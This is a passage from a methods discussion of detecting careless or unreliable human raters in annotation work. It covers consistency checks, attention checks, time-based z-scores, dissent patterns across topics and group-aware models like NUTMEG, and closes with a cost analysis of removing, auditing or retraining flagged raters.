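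If careful raters give the same yes/no label to a repeated item 75% of the time and random clickers 50%, a test that requires at least 13 matches on 20 repeated items passes 90% of careful raters and 13% of random clickers. With three labels, random clickers match only a third of the time. If careful raters still match 75% of the time, requiring at least 11 matches passes 99% of careful raters and 4% of random clickers. The time between showings also matters, because a rater who sees an item again a few minutes later may remember the first answer.

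*Consistency is Key* tested whether self-consistency shows why raters disagree, and found no evidence that it does. It proposed that an item is subjective when raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous when they also disagree with themselves. Two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications had no significant relation to raters' agreement with each other or with themselves. The experts also often disagreed with each other.

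Repeats are most informative when people have a reason to hold a view on the item. A careful rater may have no stable opinion about a routine greeting, like the one that received contradictory scores in the data Ghafouri and colleagues examined.

**Attention checks.** An attention check is an item with an undisputed answer, such as an instruction to choose the third option. Unlike a gold item on a contested topic, it doesn't require the rater to share the organiser's opinion. Honest raters occasionally fail one, so a single failure is weak evidence.

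Working time also doesn't reflect a rater's opinions, so it suits a robust z-score. Aroyo and colleagues reported a median time of 120 seconds and counted how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of that. As with scatter, it is better to take logarithms before computing the z-score. If the scaled MAD of the raters' log times is 0.4, a rater who typically takes 30 seconds has a z-score of ln(30/120)/0.4 = −3.5.

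Completion time stops being a useful sign of an unreliable rater once requesters enforce a minimum. In the survey by Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 41.5% of workers said they do other things to fill the time when a task sets a minimum, and 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. The researchers advise against rejecting work for its speed unless no human could have worked that fast. A worker who gives the items to a language model can also pass attention checks and take a plausible amount of time.

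**Deviations on related items.** A dissenter's disagreements should follow a pattern. Suppose raters score the harmfulness of eight answers. Four contain profanity and have median scores of 20, 30, 40 and 50. The other four have median scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. The table gives the median and unscaled MAD of the residuals for each of three raters.

| Rater | Profanity: median | Profanity: MAD | Other: median | Other: MAD |
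|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to profanity: 47, 54, 66, 73; 18, 41, 61, 79 | 25 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 50 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Random: 85, 10, 50, 95; 30, 70, 5, 60 | 27.5 | 27.5 | −5 | 25 |

The dissenter and the random clicker are about equally far from the pool on profanity, but the dissenter's residuals vary little within each topic. The dissenter's scatter would look large across all eight items, so the analyst has to separate the topics before measuring it.

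It is best to choose the topics before looking at the residuals. With 20 topics and a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the average rater will show a pattern on one topic by chance. A steady pattern also doesn't prove good faith, because a saboteur who overrates every answer on one subject looks just like a sincere dissenter. So does a rater who has misread one part of the instructions.

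If the analyst knows who belongs to the 15% minority in the first example, comparing those raters with their own group's median keeps nearly all of them from being flagged as unreliable. This only works if enough minority raters score each item. With five random raters per item, 44% of items have no one from the minority, and only 3% have at least three, the number needed for a median that withstands one bad rating.

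A model can instead share information across items. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label for each group. In its simulations, 150 annotators were split into groups of 80% and 20%, and each annotator labelled about 17 items. Estimated competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when the minority was 30% of the pool, but the method needed more than 15 when the minority was 10%. Both the model and the simulations assume that everyone in a group has the same opinion.

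Real groups are less uniform. Ivey and colleagues used the method to prepare training data for classifiers, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. These classifiers predicted people's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on other versions of the data, but showed no significant difference in predicting offensiveness ratings. *Who and What?* (2026) likewise suggests that much variation in labels comes from individuals' reactions to particular items rather than from their demographic traits. A dissenter can therefore be in the minority within every group the organiser has recorded.

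Demographic records may also be wrong. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 52% of workers said that questions about age lead them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. Bad raters can also claim to belong to a small group and control its median. Eight accounts are a small share of a pool of 100, but they form a majority if they all join a group with seven honest members.

### What to do with a flagged rater

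The right response depends on the probability p that the rater is unreliable, and on the cost of each mistake. If keeping an unreliable rater costs B and removing an honest one costs H, removal is cheaper than keeping when

p > H/(B + H).

Suppose keeping an unreliable rater costs $100 in damaged labels (B), and removing an honest one costs $200 in replacement work and a lost point of view (H). Removal then makes sense only if the probability that the rater is unreliable (p) is above 67%. On a factual task, where an honest rater is easy to replace, H might be $20, which would lower the threshold to 17%.

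Now suppose a robust z-score has flagged 20 raters, of whom 13 are honest dissenters and seven are careless, so p is 35%. The organiser gives them an attention test that 5% of dissenters and 90% of careless raters fail. Among those who fail, p rises to 91%, and among those who pass, it drops to 5%. The table shows the expected cost per rater of five responses, with these assumptions:

- An audit, in which a reviewer reads some of the rater's work and asks for reasons, costs $10. It reaches the right decision 90% of the time.
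- Retraining costs $15 and corrects half of unreliable raters.
- Halving a rater's weight incurs half the cost of keeping and half the cost of removal.

| Response | Passed the test (p = 5%) | Not yet tested (p = 35%) | Failed the test (p = 91%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | $5 | $35 | $91 |
| Remove | $190 | $130 | $18 |
| Halve the weight | $98 | $83 | $55 |
| Audit | $30 | $27 | $21 |
| Retrain | $18 | $33 | $61 |

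Removing all 20 flagged raters would cost $2,600, and keeping them all would cost $700. Removing only those who fail the test would cut the expected cost to $200, plus the cost of the test. These dollar figures are invented, but a cheap test is worthwhile whenever mistakes are expensive and the z-score alone leaves p near the middle of its range.

Halving the weight is never the cheapest response here because the calculation makes harm proportional to weight. Halving would cost less if harm grew with the square of the weight wrongly given or withheld, since half the weight would then do only a quarter of the harm. At p = 35%, it would then cost $41. The organiser can also reverse it later more easily than a dismissal.

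Retraining suits raters who have misunderstood the task. If it corrected 90% of unreliable raters instead of half, it would be the cheapest option at p = 35%, costing about $19. *In Search of Ambiguity* cites evidence that warning workers about likely confusions improves their labels. But the training should explain the instructions, not the majority's opinions, or it will remove dissent as effectively as deletion would. When many raters contradict themselves on the same item, the organiser should check the question's wording before blaming them.

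Requesters can drop someone's ratings and still pay for them. On Mechanical Turk, rejecting work withholds payment and also lowers the worker's approval rate, which many requesters use to decide who may take their tasks. Three rejections in 100 tasks bring the rate down to 97%, below the 98% minimum that Huang, Fleisig and Klein recommend. They advise requesters to explain every rejection, and to screen or train workers with a paid qualification task before the main work begins.
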